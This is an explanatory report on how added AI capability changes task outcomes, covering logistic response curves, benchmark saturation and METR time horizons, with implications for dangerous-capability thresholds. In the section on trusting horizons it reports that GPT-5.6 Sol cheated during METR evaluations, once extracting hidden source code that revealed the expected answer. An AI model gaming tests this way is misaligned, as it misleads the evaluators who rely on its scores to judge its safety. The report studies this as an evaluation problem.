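# When more AI capability stops changing task outcomes, and what that means for dangerous-capability thresholds

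## How capability relates to task outcomes

AI developers publish safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Any such policy depends on whether a better model would change the result of the same task.

The effect of more AI capability on outcomes varies with the task. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday uses, but is the model to use for difficult, complex or long tasks. That is one user's impression, and a controlled comparison gives better evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, piloted one in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make the same script run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the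 older Claude Opus 4.6.

*Capability* here means how well a model can perform across tasks, measured on a common scale. A *task outcome* is the result that matters on a particular task, such as success or failure, the time taken, the number of people persuaded, or the damage done. A task's *response curve* plots the outcome against capability.

Capability is the harder of these to define. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, noted that the field had no well-established conception of it. One option they described, from psychometrics (the science of mental testing), is to treat capability as a hidden quantity that explains why some models do better than others across many tests. The research group Epoch AI does roughly this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standardised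 tests for AI models) into one number. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) a value of 130 and GPT-5 (2025) a value of 150.

Which model is better can depend on the task, and a single capability score hides this. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software benchmarks alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which presents the method behind the index, acknowledges that one number cannot capture a model's abilities but uses one for simplicity. This worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, the fitted model accounted for about 81% of the variation on average.

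### What has to stay fixed

A response curve describes the effect of the model alone, so the user, the tools, the budget, any opponent and anything else that could alter the result have to stay the same.

The user can matter more than the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be involved and what to do. The three language models in the study named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%. The control group, who mostly relied on web search or their own knowledge, did better than the people using the models. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and across the study participants often left the models'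 correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models date from 2024, and current ones may get more information from a confused user. Even so, capability relates to outcomes differently for a model alone and for a member of the public using it, and results for one are a poor guide to results for the other.

*Uplift* is the usual name for how much better people do with a model than without it. In the medical study, uplift was negative for naming conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word because it presupposes that the effect is an improvement. The paper also points out that organisations use the word differently. OpenAI, for example, has applied it to changes between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. Uplift is also easy to confuse with the response curve. If two models help people by the same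 large amount, the uplift from each is large, but the curve between them is flat.

A larger reasoning budget helps some models more than others. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models as agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools, and varied how much reasoning each model could do. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 32.3% of general office-type tasks on all three attempts with a low reasoning budget and 55.9% with a high one. GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7 percentage points. If one model were given the high budget and another the low one, the difference in their scores would reflect the budgets as well as the models.

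*Elicitation* covers the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that good elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Testers who do too little will therefore place a model too far to the left on the capability axis. How much is enough depends on whose use of the model the tester is concerned about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of matching the effort to the resources of the attackers it worries about. Anwar and colleagues point out that a model that can add will multiply if the prompt explains in full how to multiply by adding, and that it is unclear whether such a prompt reveals an ability or supplies one. In practice,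 testers plotting a response curve can use the same elicitation for every model and state what it was.

Opponents are the hardest condition to hold constant. A better model may break into a given network more often in a test, but in the real world the network's owner may also have a better model to defend it.

### The logistic curve

The standard mathematical form for a response curve comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. For a task that ends in success or failure, it is:

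P = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of success, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. When θ equals b, P is halfway between the floor and the ceiling. The slope, a, sets how quickly P changes around that point. The floor is the success rate of a model with no relevant ability. Ho and colleagues note that it is 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, because guessing gets that score on average. The ceiling is the best success rate that any model can reach. Errors in a test's answer key or a real obstacle in the task that no model removes can keep it below 100%.

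Researchers measure capability and difficulty in different ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the logarithm of model size in place of θ. METR (2026) defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time a human would need for it, so a model's capability becomes the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Both quantities are then expressed in terms of human time, which non-specialists can understand. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive computer security, also has fitted task difficulties. On its task of median difficulty, greater capability raises the predicted chance of success from 42% for the lowest of three tiers of late-2026 models to 61% for the middle tier and 77% for the top one.

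A simple case shows how the curve behaves. Let the floor be 0, the ceiling 1, a = 1 and b = 0, and raise capability by one unit at three different places:

| Capability θ | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to −3 | 1.8% to 4.7% | 98.2% to 95.3% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 38% to 62% | 62% to 38% |
| 3 to 4 | 95.3% to 98.2% | 4.7% to 1.8% |

The same improvement in the model raises the success rate by 24 percentage points in the middle of the table and by about 3 at either end. At θ = 3 the success rate has little room left to rise, but one more unit of θ cuts the failure rate by more than half, from 4.7% to 1.8%. For a hospital or an airline that counts accidents, that unit may matter more than the one in the middle. Similarly, at the top of the table, one unit raises successes from 18 to 47 per thousand attempts, which matters to someone who can try a thousand times and needs only a few successes.

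Each unit of capability in this example multiplies the odds of success, P / (1 − P), by the same factor of about 2.7, so the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line and never levels off. Anyone claiming that an outcome has levelled off therefore needs to specify the outcome. The result also depends on whether success means passing once or passing every time. When Ye and colleagues injected errors into the software their agents used, the share of tasks passed at least once in three attempts stayed fairly stable, while the share passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. The standard for success matters too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two at the top of its capability index. With a lower standard, the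 same models could have differed widely in their results.

The steepness of a fitted curve depends on the units of the horizontal axis. Ho and colleagues point out that doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope gives exactly the same predictions. A curve is therefore steep only relative to something, such as the gap between successive models or a year of progress. Equal gains on one scale also need not be equal on another. When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of task length in METR's measure.

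*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) adds another caution, that difficulty cannot be estimated from test results for a problem nobody has yet solved. If every model scores zero on a task, the scores are equally consistent with the next model solving it and with no model solving it for a decade. This is a problem for safety work because the harmful tasks of most concern are often ones at which models have so far failed.

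### Steps, gradual rises and ceilings

As capability increases, an outcome can change sharply over a small range of capability (a *step*) or rise gradually over a wide range. It can also reach an *outcome ceiling*, where more capability no longer noticeably changes the result.

Two benchmarks from Epoch AI's *Methodology* give a sense of the difference. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4 on the index. Their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. Going from an expected score of 20% to one of 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Putting the index values of three well-known models into the formula gives these expected scores:

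| Index value | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 4% | 23% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 72% | 59% |
| 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 99% | 84% |

The ARC-AGI curve rises gently at low capability, climbs steeply around 145 and is flat well before 180, so its apparent shape depends on which models are compared. ARC-AGI looks close to a step across the first two models, where WeirdML climbs moderately, but appears to be nearing its ceiling across the last two. The same smooth formula produces both patterns. It is therefore more useful to ask which part of a task's curve the current and next models occupy than whether the task is a step or a ceiling. Sparse data can also make a curve look more abrupt than it is, because developers release models one at a time and a large enough jump between two releases will carry an outcome from low to high even on a fairly gentle slope.

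A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off eventually, whatever the task. The amount of money stolen or the number of people harmed has no such cap, so a logistic curve may be the wrong form for these outcomes. A flat test score may also reflect a *measurement ceiling*, where the test no longer distinguishes between better models even though their results outside it still differ.

### A step is not a capability threshold

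Discussions of AI risk often use "threshold" for both a sudden change in the world and a line in a policy. The sudden change, or step, is a property of a task under given conditions, and it exists whether or not anyone discovers it. A *capability threshold* is a level of capability, named in a developer's policy, at which stronger safeguards are required. The developer can move the threshold by rewriting the policy, but the step moves only if something about the task changes, such as the tools available or the strength of the defence.

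*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes these thresholds as "if-then" triggers. If a model has the named ability, closer assessment and stronger protections may follow. The report says that crossing a threshold signals heightened risk but does not guarantee harm. This definition does not require a threshold to sit at a step in the curve. In the worked example above, a developer could set the threshold at θ = −3, where a model succeeds 4.7% of the time, or at θ = 3, where it succeeds 95.3% of the time, and the curve would be the same.

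Safety frameworks, the policies that contain dangerous-capability thresholds, tie safeguards to a model's capability, but their purpose is to prevent harmful outcomes. They therefore have to assume, even if only implicitly, something about the response curve of the harmful task, which is how harm changes as capability rises. If harm rises steeply just above the threshold, a model slightly over it is far more dangerous than one slightly under it. If harm rises slowly, the two models are about equally dangerous, and the exact position of the threshold is partly a convention. If harm on that task has already reached its ceiling, a more capable model adds no danger there, though it may on another task. Nobody can measure this curve experimentally for the worst outcomes, so developers have to infer it from indirect evidence. General progress is a weak guide. Anwar and colleagues observed that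 larger training runs improve models overall in a predictable way, but that specific abilities remain hard to forecast.

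## When a test stops telling models apart

Developers who infer a response curve from indirect evidence mostly use benchmark scores. If scores level off, the cause may be an outcome ceiling in the task or only a measurement ceiling in the test. Developers have already run into this ambiguity with saturated tests of biological knowledge and AI research.

### How a score levels off while models improve

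The simplest reason a test stops telling models apart is that too many of its questions are easy. A question that every model gets right adds the same amount to every score. If 90 of a test's 100 questions are like this, the best and worst models can differ by at most 10 points, however far apart they are on harder work.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives evidence that such hidden differences exist. The researchers used only transcripts of problems that 16 newer models had solved correctly. They had a language model compare these with transcripts from older models of known ability, then used the comparisons to predict how the newer models would do on harder problems. Their error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that gave every new model the older models' average ability, the best guess available when all the scores are perfect. The method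 was less dependable over time. In maths and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten past periods, and it underestimated the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering).

Wrong answer keys and faulty graders lower the highest score a model can get. If they reject a share e of correct answers, a perfect model scores 1 − e, and the measured gap between any two models is also multiplied by 1 − e. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 32.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.7%. On the problems that the experts kept or repaired, the two scored 87.5% and 54.6%, so the gap between them more than doubled. The first scores cover 70 problems and the second 54, so the comparison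 is imperfect. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the problems with their original wording, after the experts had derived their own answers and used a different grader. On four of the other benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so the corrections probably favoured it.

Bad answer keys can also hide failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up samples from 15 older benchmarks that the field considered solved. On most of them, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from faulty questions or keys. The rest were real mistakes, and on most of the cleaned sets, no model from early 2025 answered every question correctly.

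Leaked questions raise scores without any gain in ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test with both leaks and bad grading. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed and found 59.4% of them faulty, usually because the tests required details missing from the problem description. A model that failed all of these roughly 82 faulty problems and solved everything else would score about 84%. Leaks made even that limit uncertain. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning used remembered release notes to supply a detail that the tests required but the task never mentioned.

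OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, so models must have passed some of them. Reviewers found that some tasks checked so little that incomplete work could pass, which means a faulty test can exaggerate progress as well as conceal it.

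Finally, a test may have too few questions to tell models apart. Suppose two models each score about 90% on 200 questions. The standard error of each score is about 2 percentage points, so the models would have to differ by about 6 points for a tester to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. Comparing the models question by question reduces the noise, but even very large tests can fail to rank models with similar scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to separate reliably.

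### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks, chosen mainly from developers' own reports and from widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the leaders are indistinguishable but well short of that score, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate them again. Their index is:

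S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. R is therefore the spread of the top five models, measured in standard errors. S is 1 when the five tie exactly (R = 0) and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which means the top five scores were within about 0.6 standard errors of each other. Fourteen had an S of at least 0.9.

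The "nearly half" figure depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise. They treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. With the ordinary formula, R is about 4.5 and S is practically zero, so the models clearly differ. With √n, R is about 0.45 and S is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues used the ordinary formula instead, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the "nearly half" figure. The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the maximum, so a high value can indicate stagnation as well as saturation.

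Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but in a regression on all the factors together, age and test size were the most consistently associated with saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because having more questions reduces the standard error in the formula, which lowers S for the same spread of scores. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

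### Where scores level off

The score at which a benchmark plateaus can hint at why it plateaus. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index to coding, maths and question-answering benchmarks from that dataset and added seven writing benchmarks. Top scores on the saturated maths tests were close to perfect. Most writing tests and two question-answering sets with ambiguous questions were saturated well below the maximum.

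Majumdar explains the low plateaus with a limit set by the task itself, I(X;Y) / H(Y), which is the share of the uncertainty about the desired output Y that the input X removes. For a fully specified addition problem, it is 1. For a short story it is lower, partly because the prompt leaves out details the user could have added and partly because readers disagree about what is good. More context can supply the missing details, but nothing can remove the disagreement. If this explanation is right, writing has a real outcome ceiling.

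The benchmark data only weakly support this. Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores awarded by judges need their own noise estimates. A judge who cannot tell a good story from an excellent one would produce the same low plateau. In question answering, flawed questions are another possible explanation. Vendrow and colleagues found problems with up to 30% of the examples in three reading-comprehension sets.

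Another way to look for saturation is to check whether small models catch up with large ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of openly available models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate, for each model size, the score that only the top 2% exceed. At 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, that score rose over the period from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of a competition maths benchmark, so the best small models are close to the maximum. On MMLU-Pro, which relies mostly on knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead.

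In the fitted model, the effect of size on the log-odds of success late in the period was larger on the maths benchmark (0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47). Size still helped in maths, but with the score already at 94%, it could add only a few points. That looks more like a measurement ceiling than the end of any benefit from larger models.

These data are observational, because Zhang and colleagues used models that developers had chosen to release instead of training a series that differed only in size. Newer small models also have different training data and better fine-tuning, and some may have seen the test questions. The researchers looked for leaks by checking whether models released after a 2025 maths exam did better on it than their scores on an older maths test predicted. The models did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). But the older test was public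 before any of these models came out, so the comparison would miss leaks that inflated both scores.

### A spreadsheet agent that stopped improving

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SheetMind*, ran several models inside the same spreadsheet agent on 221 tasks. GPT-5 completed 61.1% of them and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5-mini completed 58.4%. Both models failed on the same 83 tasks, and their results differed on only 12, of which GPT-5 solved nine and GPT-5-mini solved three. A fair coin tossed 12 times would give a split at least that uneven with a probability of 0.146, so GPT-5's lead could easily be luck. Chen and colleagues conclude that capability saturates above the level of GPT-3.5, a much older model that scored 42.1%. They also note that 221 tasks are enough to detect differences of about 5 percentage points or more, so the test could have missed a smaller real advantage.

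The failures changed even where the scores barely did. The counts below follow from the percentages that Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | Failed tasks | Never finished | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 128 | 59% (about 76) | 24% (about 31) |
| GPT-5-mini | 92 | 42% (39) | 28% (26) |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 30% (about 26) | 34% (about 29) |

Better models stalled much less often but produced about as many workbooks with wrong values, so wrong values made up a growing share of the remaining failures. From GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, stalled runs fell by about 13 but the score rose by only six tasks, which suggests that some runs that would have stalled now finish with a different fault. A user can see that a run has stalled, but may not notice a wrong number in a finished workbook. The pass rate counts both as failures, so the user's experience can change, and even get worse, while the score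 stays flat.

The limit at about 60% could come from the model, the software around it or the grading. There is strong evidence that the software can set a limit. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agent's roughly 30 high-level spreadsheet commands with eight basic ones, GPT-5-mini's score fell by 47.1 points, to below the 9% that an untouched workbook gets. Some of the 83 shared failures may be on tasks that need something the 30 commands cannot do. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same models in different software on finance spreadsheets, and agents in the AI companies' own software scored clearly higher than the rest.

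Grading may also account for part of the limit. The checker in SheetMind compares each result with a reference workbook, down to chart titles and legends, and 17 of GPT-5-mini's 92 failures were wrong or missing charts. A user might have accepted some of those. Graders can also be too lenient. Yen and colleagues describe an agent that added up the wrong quarters but got the right number by coincidence, and a grader that compared only values would have passed it. The wrong values in SheetMind look more like model errors than grading errors. The interface made far more difference than the choice between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so further gains are most likely to come from improving it, but nobody can tell how many of the 83 failures each cause explains without reading them.

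### Checks for telling the two ceilings apart

Testers can start by reading the failed items. If most are correct answers that the grader rejected, the test is causing the ceiling. Testers should also read a sample of the passes, because auditing only the failures can only raise scores. Statistical screening reduces the work. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of models' answers to flag suspect questions, and 81% of the flagged questions were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

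If the failures are genuine, or there are hardly any, testers can try harder versions of the task. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) uses business workbooks with almost 12 sheets on average. Eight models in the same agent software scored between 7.2% and 34.9%, so models still differ at spreadsheet work. This does not prove that they differ on simple spreadsheets, where the outcome may have reached its ceiling, so the harder version has to resemble the work that matters. The scoring rule also affects the results. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 77.2% of the required cells right on average, but a much smaller share of complete workbooks.

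Models with equal pass rates can still differ in time and cost. GPT-5-mini costs a fifth as much as GPT-5, so it completes far more work per dollar on the SheetMind tasks. But a stronger model that finishes the same tasks in half the time changes the outcome for anyone with a deadline, or for an attacker who has to act before a defender responds.

Averaging several runs of a test can separate models without any new questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from each model's varying answers, which averaging reduces, usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Repeated runs also show whether a model can't solve a question or solves it only some of the time. On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.7% per attempt but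 solved 91.4% of the questions at least once in four attempts, so a more consistent model could still score well above 78.7%.

The last check is to vary the elicitation, with a larger reasoning budget, different tools or different agent software. *SpreadsheetBench 2* tested GLM-5 in four kinds of agent software. The model got a similar share of cells right in each, but completed fewer whole tasks in the general-purpose coding tools. If scores rise above the plateau when the set-up changes, the set-up was at least part of the limit. If scores stay at the plateau through all of these changes, and the failures are genuine, an outcome ceiling is the better explanation for the models, tools and budgets tested.

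## Long tasks: how reliability on each step becomes success or failure

A model that gets 99% of single steps right has almost no room to improve on a test of single steps, but it fails more often than it succeeds on a task that needs 100 such steps in a row. Scores on a short test can therefore level off near the maximum while results on longer tasks are still changing a great deal.

### Success over many steps

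Suppose a task has n steps and any error ruins it. The model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps. Its chance of completing two steps is p × p, and its chance of completing all n is:

P = pⁿ

Setting P to 0.5 and solving for n gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed with even odds |
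|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

The success rate over 100 steps is still only 0.6% when step accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. It reaches 90% when step accuracy is 99.9%, and can then rise by at most 10 more percentage points. The number of steps in the last column has no upper limit. When errors are rare, it is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps.

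The rise looks like a cliff when step accuracy is on the horizontal axis, but much less so on the capability scale of the logistic curve, where each unit multiplies the odds of getting a step right by a fixed factor. For success over 100 steps to go from 10% to 90%, the error rate per step has to fall from about 2.3% to 0.1%, a factor of 22. For 1,000 steps, it has to fall from about 0.23% to 0.01%, which is the same factor. On the scale where a single step takes 4.4 units of capability to go from 10% to 90%, a long task takes about 3.1 units, whatever its length. Adding steps makes the curve somewhat steeper, but mainly it moves the rise to a higher level of capability. (Researchers dispute how far all-or-nothing scoring of this kind explains sudden jumps in benchmark scores.)

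### Catching and repairing errors

Few real tasks end at the first mistake. If a model catches and repairs a share r of its failed steps, its success rate per step becomes p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.9, the rate per step rises to 0.995, and success over 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 61%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons models can complete longer tasks, along with greater reliability, better reasoning and better use of tools.

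Checking can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that prompting a model to reconsider its answers can spoil correct ones, and recommends that evaluators count both repairs and spoiled answers. If checking spoils a share f of correct steps, the effective success rate is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r. In the example above, f = 0.01 cuts success over 100 steps from 61% to 23%. For a model with p = 0.999, the same check lowers success from 90% to 36%, because the model makes few errors for the check to repair. So a checking routine that helps a weak model may lower a strong one's success rate, and a tester who uses the same software for both could mistake the result for a ceiling.

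### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that errors fall at random across steps and runs. If they don't, the same average step accuracy can produce almost any result. Take three models that each get 99% of steps right on a 100-step task:

- The errors of one model are independent, so it completes 37% of runs.
- Another gets 99 steps right every time but can't do the remaining one, and completes none.
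- The errors of the last all fall in one run out of every hundred, where it misunderstands the task at the start and gets every step wrong. It completes 99% of runs.

When steps differ in difficulty, the chance of success is the product of their separate probabilities, so it can't exceed the probability of the hardest step. If one step depends on something that no model improves, and it works 40% of the time, that step is a *bottleneck*, and success on the whole task levels off at 40% however good the model is at everything else. Removing the bottleneck can raise the success rate sharply. Testers can tell whether a task has a bottleneck by running it repeatedly and recording where each run fails, but not from average step accuracy alone.

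### An experiment on execution alone

A model can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, has a bad plan, or makes a mistake while carrying out a good plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates the third cause with a task that supplies both the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge is in a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, and the plan is a list of words to look up. On every turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

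In the simplest version, models got one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers compared models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error, which implies an average accuracy of no more than about 95% per turn. Larger models lasted for clearly more turns, although the task needed no extra knowledge. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking, but with at most four sizes per family, they did not try to fit a scaling law.

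Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect when the history was entirely correct, but accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and greater size did not prevent the decline. They call this effect self-conditioning. It matters for tasks where errors can be repaired, because one mistake makes another more likely. It can't affect the chance of a flawless run, since it starts only after the first error.

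Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers then measured how many words leading reasoning models of 2025 could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one per 540. On a test of single steps, these two models would have scored 99.99% and 99.8%, which most testers would have considered a tie.

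Adding up numbers from a list is far simpler than real work, where the number of steps depends on the plan and more than one plan may be right. Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Some of their results are probably out of date. Without written reasoning, the largest models they tested could not reliably add more than six words in a turn. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a late-2026 model under the same restriction on a different set of tasks. It estimates that Astra succeeds half the time at tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes, with especially clear gains on tasks that require reasoning in sequence. The same group had predicted about 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate is rough because Astra scored close to the maximum on the test set.

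### METR's time horizon

Real work doesn't divide into equal steps, so METR's scale of human time is a more practical measure of length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. AI agents then attempt each task, normally six times. METR fits the logistic curve to each agent's results, and with difficulty measured in human time it becomes:

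P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵃ)

Here t is the human time for the task, a is the slope, and h is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents do finish a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

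The two horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the ratio would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, whatever the rate. GPT-5's success rate therefore fell more gradually with task length than the simple formula predicts.

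METR's results for individual tasks suggest why. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts per task would have given mixed results on about 97% of tasks. Tasks of similar length evidently differ a lot in how hard they are for a model, and some contain a step it can't do, so trying those again doesn't help much.

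Horizons have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes in 2025 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), puts GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

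These numbers can be used to estimate roughly how abruptly outcomes change on software tasks of a fixed length. If GPT-5's curve kept its shape as horizons grew, average success on such tasks would take 7.8 doublings of the horizon to rise from 10% to 90%, or about 28 months at 3.6 months per doubling. With a constant error rate, it would take about 4.5 doublings, or 16 months. Either way, the rise is fast but spread over several model releases. Success on a single task with a bottleneck could still change much more suddenly than the average.

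### How far to trust the horizons

Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is so wide because the tests had few very long tasks, and many of those had estimated rather than measured human times. METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The November update added longer tasks.

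Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to estimate. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs. The problem seems to be worst on long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes.

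The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A bias that grew with task difficulty could still distort the trend, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one.

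Equal multiples of human time also aren't equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of an apparent jump in the horizon may come from this range, where difficulty barely rises with human time.

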